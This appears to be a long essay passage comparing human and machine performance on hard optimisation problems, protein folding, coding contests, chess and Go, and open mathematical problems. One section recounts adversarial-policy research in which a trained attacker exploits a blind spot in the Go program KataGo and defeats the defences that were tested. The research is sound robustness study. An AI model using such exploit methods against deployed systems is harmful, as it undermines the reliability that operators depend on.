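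People do worse on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In 2016, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave volunteers instances with 10 to 12 items. Only a minority found the best selection, and those who did seemed not to realise it. Twelve items allow 4,096 selections, which a computer can check in less than a thousandth of a second. Instances that computer scientists class as more complex were also harder for the volunteers. In 2022, Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues found the same pattern with small knapsack, travelling salesman and satisfiability puzzles. People made more mistakes on puzzles near the critical ratio between solvable and unsolvable instances.

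### Protein folding

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Ramez Naam as saying that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that no protein could try them all, yet many proteins fold within seconds.

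Theorists have studied a simplified version of protein folding, in which the protein is a chain of beads on a grid and some of the beads repel water. The problem is to fold the chain so that as many water-repelling beads as possible touch one another. In 1998, two groups of researchers proved this NP-hard, one for two-dimensional grids and the other for three-dimensional grids.

The proofs that protein folding is hard cover every possible chain, including many that no organism has ever made. If a real protein encoded a truly hard instance, it would also have trouble reaching its lowest-energy shape and would probably get stuck half-folded. Since a protein that folds unreliably is of little use to a cell, evolution mostly preserves chains that fold quickly. The proteins whose shapes biologists want to predict are therefore unusually easy cases.

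Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, starts by collecting related proteins from other species, and it never simulates folding. If two links touch in the folded shape, a mutation that makes one bulkier may ruin the protein unless another mutation makes the other smaller. Positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together in space.

AlphaFold uses this evidence to estimate how every pair of positions is related, and then makes the estimates consistent with each other. For example, if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. AlphaFold works out where the atoms go from these estimates, then passes the result through the network several more times to refine it. The network learned to do this mainly from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over several decades.

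In 2020 AlphaFold was the most accurate entrant at CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and it scored 87 in the hardest category. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters had by then published roughly 190,000 structures, each of which can take months or years to determine.

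The predictions are less reliable than these figures suggest. AlphaFold 2 was confident about the position of only 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, though many of the others belong to stretches with no fixed shape. Its accuracy also dropped steeply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with new measurements and found that they typically differed by 1.0 ångströms, compared with 0.6 ångströms between two measurements of the same protein in different crystals.

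Some proteins switch between two shapes. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested AlphaFold on such proteins, and it predicted both shapes for about a third of those it had probably seen in training. Of seven it had not seen, it got one right. AlphaFold 3, released the same year, sometimes predicts an ordered structure where a protein has none. It also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. When researchers changed a protein's binding site so that a molecule should no longer fit, AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often placed the molecule there anyway.

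One would expect these mistakes from a system that has learned the patterns of natural proteins but captures the physics only partly. Biologists found that they could get most of what they wanted without exact simulation, though Naam may well be right that exact simulation is intractable. Nobody could do AlphaFold's job with pen and paper. AlphaFold is vastly faster than a laboratory but somewhat less accurate, and it could not have existed without the laboratories' data.

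### Programming contests for NP-hard tasks

AlphaFold had decades of data on a single problem. In heuristic programming contests, people and AI systems instead get an unfamiliar optimisation problem and a few hours or days to work on it. The Japanese company AtCoder runs the best-known contests. Nobody can compute the best possible answer in time, so contestants write programs that find good answers, and AtCoder scores the programs on instances the contestants haven't seen.

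Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's AI agent came 21st out of 1,000 in a coding contest in May 2025. At the world finals that summer, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours but came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* gives his winning margin as about 9.5 per cent.

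In December 2025 Sakana's agent finished first in a four-hour contest, ahead of 804 people. The task was to plan a factory with machines that make apples and machines that make those machines. The agent used simulated annealing, a common method that makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one early on to avoid getting stuck. It also found a useful trick, which was to count machines as valuable before they were running.

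Sakana AI reports that the agent made 4,773 calls to language models and that the whole attempt cost about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. He still thought people showed better judgement in one part of the task, but said they could not match the agent's amount of trial and error. Although the agent won this contest, its results across contests would have ranked it 66th overall.

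The organisers of the two-day finals in July 2026 chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Psyho said in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) that OpenAI's system "completely demolished" the human finalists. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to reach its score, but stressed how hard this was to predict. By that estimate, the system's lead was an efficiency gap, which became a solubility gap because the finalists could not reach its score before the deadline.

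OpenAI also won the separate division for exact algorithms. Its model solved all five problems, and the human runner-up scored about half as many points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that this model was comparable to GPT-5.6, had no internet access and ran with a small program that let it use more computing power.

The best programs for famous problems reflect decades of work, so they are a harder comparison than a few days of human work. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI coding agents against such programs. The study asked agents to write programs from scratch and, separately, to improve programs that experts had written. It then tested the results on instances the agents had not seen.

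| Task and measure (lower is better) | Expert program | Agents from scratch | Agents improving an expert program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, 21,215–47,608 cities: excess over best known tour | 0.014% | 0.40–2.20% | 0.014–0.073% |
| Ordering 300–800 jobs through a factory: excess over reference time | 2.05% | −0.46 to −0.22% | 0.45–1.08% |
| Cutting glass sheets: glass wasted | 5.3% | 18.7–27.4% | 5.2–5.3% |

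On the factory problem, the agents working from scratch beat the expert program and, on average, the benchmark's reference times. They also did better than the agents that started from the expert's code, perhaps because a mediocre starting point held those agents back. Lv and colleagues compared the agents with only two human programs, and stronger ones may exist.

On the travelling salesman problem, even the best program written from scratch had an error about 28 times as large as the expert's. Changing one number in the expert program, the size of the pool of tours it combines, from 300 to 100 cut its error from 2.24 to 0.014 per cent, and none of the agents beat that. The gains made by agents that improved the expert program look large because they are measured against its original settings.

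The agents' glass-cutting programs wasted at least three times as much glass as a program based on the winner of a 2018 industrial contest, though their plans always met the intricate constraints, which include defects in the sheets and rules about the order of the cuts. The agents did better at scheduling maintenance on the French electricity grid. Their programs produced a valid schedule in 44 or 45 of 45 test runs, while the expert program did so in only 24.

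Three Chinese models wrote all the programs that were created from scratch. Lv and colleagues tested OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra only on improving the first two expert programs in the table. Its travelling salesman program had the smallest error of any agent's during development but the largest on the bigger test instances, mostly because of two very large instances. The program relied on patterns that did not hold at larger sizes.

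### When the patterns run out

In each of these cases, knowledge about the instances replaces most of the search. A SAT solver gathers that knowledge as it works on a formula, Concorde uses general facts about tours, and AlphaFold learned from measured proteins. A reasoner with more of this knowledge can be far ahead of others if the instances have enough structure to make it useful. Similar solvers can handle millions of variables from a chip design but struggle with several hundred random ones, so structure can increase the solvable size more than a thousandfold. Without structure, a reasoner has to rely on raw computing power, which increases the solvable size very little.

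Someone who knows a heuristic can also construct instances on which it performs badly. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Art of Being Difficult* using FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that works much like AlphaEvolve. They refined its output by hand and found instances on which standard heuristics for the knapsack problem and several other problems performed worse than anyone had previously shown. Some of the earlier results had improved little in over a decade.

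Puzzle designers do something similar for human players. In Sokoban, a game from 1982, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, and following an obvious rule such as "get boxes onto the marked squares first" often makes a level impossible to finish. For years people were better at it than programs. Around 2000, the best program solved about two thirds of a standard set of 90 levels, all of which people had solved. In 2020, Festival became the first program to solve all 90.

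The software developer Andrew Healey then used AI agents to write a stronger solver, without writing any code himself. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes the project, which took 14 days, used about 430 agents and cost the equivalent of $3,500. The new program was about three times as fast as its rivals on levels they could also solve, and it solved 24 levels that no program had solved before. With ten minutes per level, it solved ten more levels than Festival did, out of 3,272.

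## How far above the best humans are machines at board games?

Programs overtook the best people at checkers and chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016. Board games give some of the cleanest measurements of a gap between people and machines, because every game ends in a clear result and players have recorded millions of games.

### What a rating difference means

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score of a game, in which a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

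1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* applies this formula to Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of about 2882 is the highest any person has reached, and Komodo, a leading chess program (or "engine") of 2016 with a rating of 3358. With a lead of 476 points, Komodo should score an average of 0.94 per game. If every game has a winner, Carlsen has a 0.06 chance of winning each one and must win at least three to take a five-game match, so Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of matches. Draws would change this calculation, because a score of 0.94 could also mean 88 wins and 12 draws in 100 games.

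Engines have improved a lot since then. In May 2026 CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests engines, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. That is 910 points above Carlsen's peak and gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.995 per game. Carlsen would win about one game in 190 if there were no draws, or draw about one in 95 if he never won. Without draws, he would win about one five-game match in 700,000. The same gap separates Carlsen at his peak from a good club player rated about 1970.

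The result for 2026 is less certain than it looks. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change its predictions. Engines play almost all their rated games against other engines, so the testers have to choose where their scale starts. Pohl (2026), who runs another rating list, sets Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines no longer have realistic human ratings. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) lists the same engine at 4081 in Fischer Random, a kind of chess with shuffled starting positions.

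Draws also distort the rating scale. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 27,000 games between a new version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. It won more than six times as often as it lost, but it scored only 64 per cent because so many games were drawn. That score corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Nobody knows how many points the same improvement would be worth against people, who make more mistakes.

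### Chess without a knight or a rook

Handicap games avoid this problem because people play in them. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on a neural network, has special versions for games it starts with a piece missing. An ordinary engine is poorly suited to these games because it chooses moves assuming good replies, and when it is a knight down, every move loses against good replies. The special versions aim for complicated or blocked positions in which a person is likely to make mistakes.

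The table combines results from Larry Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and two reports from the Leela Chess Zero project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman is a grandmaster who works on Leela's handicap versions. In most of the fast games, each player had about three minutes, plus one or two seconds per move.

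| Leela's handicap | Results in fast games | Human rating for an even match in slow games |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Players in the world top 50 scored 4% in 80 games | about 2600 |
| A rook | Players in the world top 50 won 9, drew 11 and lost 39 | about 2400 |
| Its queen, in return for a knight | One elite grandmaster won 20–14; no other titled player broke even | no estimate |

A player who scores 4 per cent with an extra knight has a deficit of about 550 rating points, even with that advantage. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, did better than most but still lost 14–2. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

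People do much better when they have time to think. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, Kaufman and others, 2025) covers eight games in which Benjamin, a former US champion, had an extra knight against Leela and an hour plus 30 seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five. The same week, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 to Leela in fast games.

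The Jerusalem tournament also used slow games, with 90 minutes for each person. With one rook fewer than its opponents, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The opponents were much weaker than Caruana, with an average rating of 2166. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97 per cent on an automatic measure of move accuracy.

If a player rated 2600 would break even in a slow match at knight odds, a player at Carlsen's peak would score more than 80 per cent. An extra knight would then be worth more than the machine's lead over the best human in slow chess, but much less than its lead in fast chess. This comparison favours the human, because Leela ran on a home computer and spent only a second or two on most moves against Benjamin. But the gap still depends heavily on how much time the human has to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that moving from fast to slow games improves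 human play at rook odds by about 600 points.

### Two stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, played three games against the open-source program KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, valued this head start at about 18.5 points of territory. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. By that estimate, KataGo made up about 14 points of its deficit in the second game and 7 in the third.

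The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Morse added that the organisers had turned down some settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. He estimated that another program, FineArt, wins about 90 per cent of the time when it gives professionals two stones and they have only a minute per move.

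Before strong programs existed, professionals guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. Shin's result is compatible with that guess but cannot confirm it, because nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play.

### Positions with known answers

Checkers is one game in which we can compare human play with perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and the work took 18 years.

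The best human checkers player was close to perfect. Marion Tinsley, the long-time world champion, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses were to Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, in a match that Tinsley won. They played again in 1994 and drew all six games before illness forced Tinsley to withdraw. A perfect player could hardly have had a better record in ordinary competition, so a machine had little room to improve on his results.

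Chess has far too many positions for a similar proof today, but computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They work backwards from checkmate, marking the positions from which a player can force a win in one move, then two, and so on. The resulting tables cover about 423 trillion positions, more than 100 times as many as the six-piece tables, which cover about 3.8 trillion. If that ratio continued, a million times as much computing and storage would add only about three more pieces, bringing the total to about ten of the 32 that start a game.

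A grandmaster can fail to win even a simple solved position. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson invited Walter Browne, then US champion, to win with a king and queen against a king and rook. The defender used a table of perfect moves. The table showed a win within 31 moves, but Browne did not manage it in the 50 that the rules allowed. After studying the endgame, he tried again from another position and succeeded on the fiftieth move.

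Chess players can also be wrong after centuries of collective study. They had long believed that a knight could draw against two bishops in a certain defensive position. In 1983 Thompson's tables proved that the bishops win, although it can take 66 moves.

The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would do no better in endgames like this than someone who had learned chess the day before. An engine without tables cannot calculate 549 moves ahead either, so it has to rely on general judgement, as a person does, and that judgement is sometimes wrong. In 2021 Rejwana Haque and colleagues checked Leela's play against tables for small endgames and found that it made some mistakes that changed the result, though fewer when it searched more.

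Both humans and engines can be far from perfect in such positions, but most games never reach them. A player can therefore be very bad at a 549-move endgame without it affecting their rating.

### Search, judgement and diminishing returns

Strong play comes from calculating possible continuations (search) and judging the positions they lead to. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. The version of Leela that played Benjamin examined only 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move. It could give a grandmaster a knight because it judged each position so much better than Deep Blue did.

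Morse sees the same difference between Shin and KataGo. He thought Shin was the better calculator in their three games. But a person who has calculated two continuations correctly may still be unable to tell which leaves him eight points ahead and which nine. KataGo's network is much better at judging this.

Search still adds a great deal of strength. In 2017 DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on its own Go scale. The same network was rated 3,055 when it chose each move without looking ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0, so there was evidently plenty of room to improve on the best humans in Go.

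Better methods can reach the same strength with less computation. In Go, KataGo matched ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of a DeepMind program, with about a fiftieth of the training computation, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. In chess, Stockfish 17 needs at most a sixth of the time Stockfish 14 needed to analyse a game equally well.

The clearest measurements of diminishing returns come from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. In 2021 Andy Jones trained many programs on small Hex boards, where he could compare them with nearly perfect play. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until the programs approached perfect play, and then the gains stopped. On larger boards, programs needed more computation to reach the same level.

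Chess may be close to such a ceiling when games start from the usual position. In 2020 DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik had AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, play chess against itself. About 88 per cent of the games were draws at one second per move, and about 98 per cent at one minute. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, even a perfect player might score barely more than half the points against such an opponent.

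Stockfish's own tests show less sign of a ceiling. Its developers report gains of up to 50 Elo points for Stockfish 16 over version 15, then up to 46, 46 and 44 for versions 17, 18 and 19. However, they often test from openings that already favour one side, which leads to fewer draws. So engines are still getting better at winning or saving difficult positions, but the extra skill may rarely change the result of games played from the normal starting position.

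### How wide is the human range?

If we take the engine ratings at face value, the best engines' 910-point lead over the best humans is large compared with the difference between two grandmasters, but a little less than half the gap between human beginners and world champions. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts beginners at about 800 and world champions at about 2800.

Machines took decades to cross that range. Chess programs needed roughly 40 years to rise from 1300 to 2800. AI Impacts estimates that Go programs took about 25 years to cross most of the range, and that checkers programs took about 40 years to get from challenging a respectable amateur to playing at world-class level.

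This is evidence against an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He reasoned that because human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with the brains of other animals, an AI would pass quickly from the level of an ordinary person to that of Einstein. The blog Slate Star Codex found the evidence from games hard to reconcile with this argument and considered several explanations. One is that the brain did not evolve for chess, so a beginner uses very little of its power on the game and may play almost as badly as possible, while an expert has learned to use much more. If so, the wide range of human skill at chess is partly due to the game itself, and the range in something like understanding speech could be much narrower.

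Readers of the blog added that people hold contests against machines only in activities where both have a chance of winning, so nobody organises matches in adding up spreadsheets. Games at which humans and machines were comparable for decades may therefore be unusual.

How widely human skill varies is a poor guide to how far machines can surpass the best humans. In checkers, Tinsley was already near the top of the possible range. In Go, DeepMind's programs gained more than 1,400 rating points in about a year and a half after they had already beaten one of the best players in the world.

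### Amateurs against a superhuman program

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 99 per cent of its games when KataGo used no search, and more than 97 per cent when KataGo used some search. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports the same figures.

Amateurs could easily beat the program, but it exploited a blind spot in KataGo. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and KataGo lost all those stones at once.

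People could learn the trick, though discovering it had taken a great deal of computing. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without help from a computer during play.

Amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who play normally. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because they give each player a single number. KataGo's rating measures its strength against the opponents it usually plays and is a poor guide to its worst case.

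KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none held against newly trained attackers. These won 91 per cent of games against the version with added examples, 81 per cent against the repeatedly trained version and 78 per cent against the new kind of network. Most of the successful attacks still used rings of stones, so the defences had not completely removed even this one weakness.

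## What do the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 show?

Solving an open mathematical problem is a more demanding test for an AI system than beating one person at chess, because a problem stays open only while everyone who tries it fails. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of such problems, including several of the most famous in mathematics. These results are the best evidence so far of a solubility gap between AI systems and a whole research field. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard people had tried to solve each problem, which varied a great deal.

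### Four thousand problems in October

OpenAI began training an internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One of them was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and has a million-dollar prize. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

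On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems in all, so we can treat the release as an experiment with a known number of failures.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| Solution of special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
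| Other progress | about 38 | 1% |
| No reported progress | about 3,630 | 91% |

Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a version of the chatbot that thinks for longer. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole experiment cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, which is much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

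The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections to scientific papers, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspected that people would find more errors.

A Lean proof guards against such mistakes. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs. In November the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45 per cent of the papers had such code. Checking that the Lean statement matches the original problem can be quick. For example, the statement of the release's main result on prime numbers is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

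OpenAI had disclosed less about an earlier set of results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, covers ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not given the number of failures. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2 per cent. The cost is also unclear. OpenAI said the tokens needed cost roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That seems to be the total for all ten problems, but Willison read it as the cost of each.

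### A short proof that people had missed

A graph is a set of dots joined by lines, and a cycle double cover is a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. In the 1970s several mathematicians conjectured that every graph has a cycle double cover unless a single line is the only link between two of its parts. For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph, and the outlines of its six faces are a cycle double cover because each of the 12 edges belongs to two faces. The conjecture is harder to prove for graphs that can't be drawn on flat paper without lines crossing, because they have no such faces to use.

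OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture in July 2026. Howlett (2026) describes the prompt in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. It told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents, not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. If all 64 agents worked for eight hours, they would work 512 hours in total, or about three months of one person's working time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort.

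The proof is short and contains few new ideas. It combines methods that people had already tried and takes them a little further. Sutherland thinks a reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students spend less time on problems considered hard. He expects AI systems to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If he is right, mathematicians may have worked seriously on this problem for far less than the 50 years it went without a proof, and a mathematician who had kept trying might have found this one.

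### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula gives roughly how many primes are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the formula's error to the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which the function equals zero. These inputs are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann hypothesized that their real parts are all exactly 1/2. If he was right, the error is never much more than the square root of x.

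In August 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to try to settle the hypothesis. Claude failed but proved a related result, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver at each edge, which became narrower further along. The new bound limits the error in the count of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16, and the new bound allows an error of about 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million under the full hypothesis. OpenAI says this result took more than the usual procedure, so it probably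 took far longer than the three-hour average.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. In a four-page note quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), he wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". He added that the method also proves the generalized hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions. He released millions of lines of Lean code with the note. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages.

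Alpöge is an expert and worked on the proof himself, so it is stronger evidence about what a mathematician and an AI system can do together than about what Claude could have done alone. Still, no person could have produced this particular proof without a computer, because writing it down at ten pages a day, every day, would take 68 years. A much shorter proof may exist, and people might have found that one eventually.

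### A five-page counterexample

When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is. The axis is an invariant subspace, a part of a space that a transformation maps into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every linear transformation of a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates maps some line into itself. Mathematicians use this to break complicated transformations into simpler pieces.

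The invariant subspace problem is whether every linear transformation of Hilbert space that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. Hilbert space has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed transformations with no such subspace in other infinite-dimensional spaces. The question remained open for Hilbert space, and in 2023 Enflo posted a paper arguing that such a subspace always exists there.

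Anthropic posted a five-page paper on 2 December 2026 that constructs a transformation with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, proving that such transformations exist. An internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three separate proof checkers.

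The hard part of this proof was finding the right construction among all the possible ones. The proof is only five pages long, so its length doesn't explain why people missed it. Experts had worked on the problem for decades, and at least one of the best had recently been trying to prove the wrong answer. This makes the result better evidence of a gap in mathematical ability than the cycle double cover proof, though people may have neglected the right approach by chance.

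### Spheres that only look ordinary

Topologists treat two shapes as the same if one can stretch and bend into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth in both directions, with no creases or corners. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere by the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) recounts how related questions were settled. Stephen Smale settled dimensions five and higher in 1961, Michael Freedman settled the looser version of the four-dimensional question in 1982, and Grigori Perelman settled three dimensions in 2002–2003.

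An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth version in six papers dated 4 December 2026, which total about 465 pages according to 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026). To prove that two spaces differ smoothly, a mathematician looks for an invariant, a quantity that no smooth change can alter, and shows that it differs between the two. The papers do this in two ways, one using an invariant from knot theory and the other counting solutions to equations that came from physics. The Lean proof uses the second method. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the papers extend the result to infinitely many.

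The knot-theory proof relies on tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the proof followed a research programme Morrison had helped to create. People had therefore chosen a promising direction and built some of the tools, but had not reached the result.

| Problem | Open since | People's part in the solution | Length |
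|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover | 1970s | wrote a prompt that urged persistence | short |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | a mathematician worked with Claude | over 250,000 pages |
| Invariant subspace | at least the 1950s | checked the argument and improved the presentation | five pages |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | at least 1982 | had earlier built tools that one of the proofs uses | about 465 pages |

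### Problems with known answers

The research group Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath measures a different ability. The people who wrote its problems already know the answers, so it can show an efficiency gap over experts but not a solubility gap. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

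When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The earlier scores are not strictly comparable with the last one, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026. These corrections could explain part of the rise, but not most of it.

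OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original test, along with their solutions. This does not seem to have helped GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

### Which problems, and how much human work?

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems in its October experiment, and the success rate depends heavily on that choice. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a rate of 45 per cent, and an easier list of problems could explain the difference. A test would be fairer if outsiders chose the problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes such a test from February 2026, in which mathematicians set ten research problems they had solved but not published. OpenAI's model at the time attempted all ten, and the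 company thought at least five attempts were probably correct.

Some of the October problems were well known, however. Leech and colleagues count 90 that are among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model made progress on 18 per cent of them, twice its rate on the list as a whole. We would expect the opposite if the model had succeeded only on problems that nobody cared about. But famous problems have the advantage of a large literature, and OpenAI may have spent more computing on them.

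Any list of open problems is also biased in favour of AI, because it leaves out every problem that people have solved. Success on such a list proves that AI systems can solve some problems that people have not, but people may still be able to solve problems that the AI cannot. To test that, someone would have to give the same model the problems that people solved without AI in a recent year, and make sure that it had not seen the solutions.

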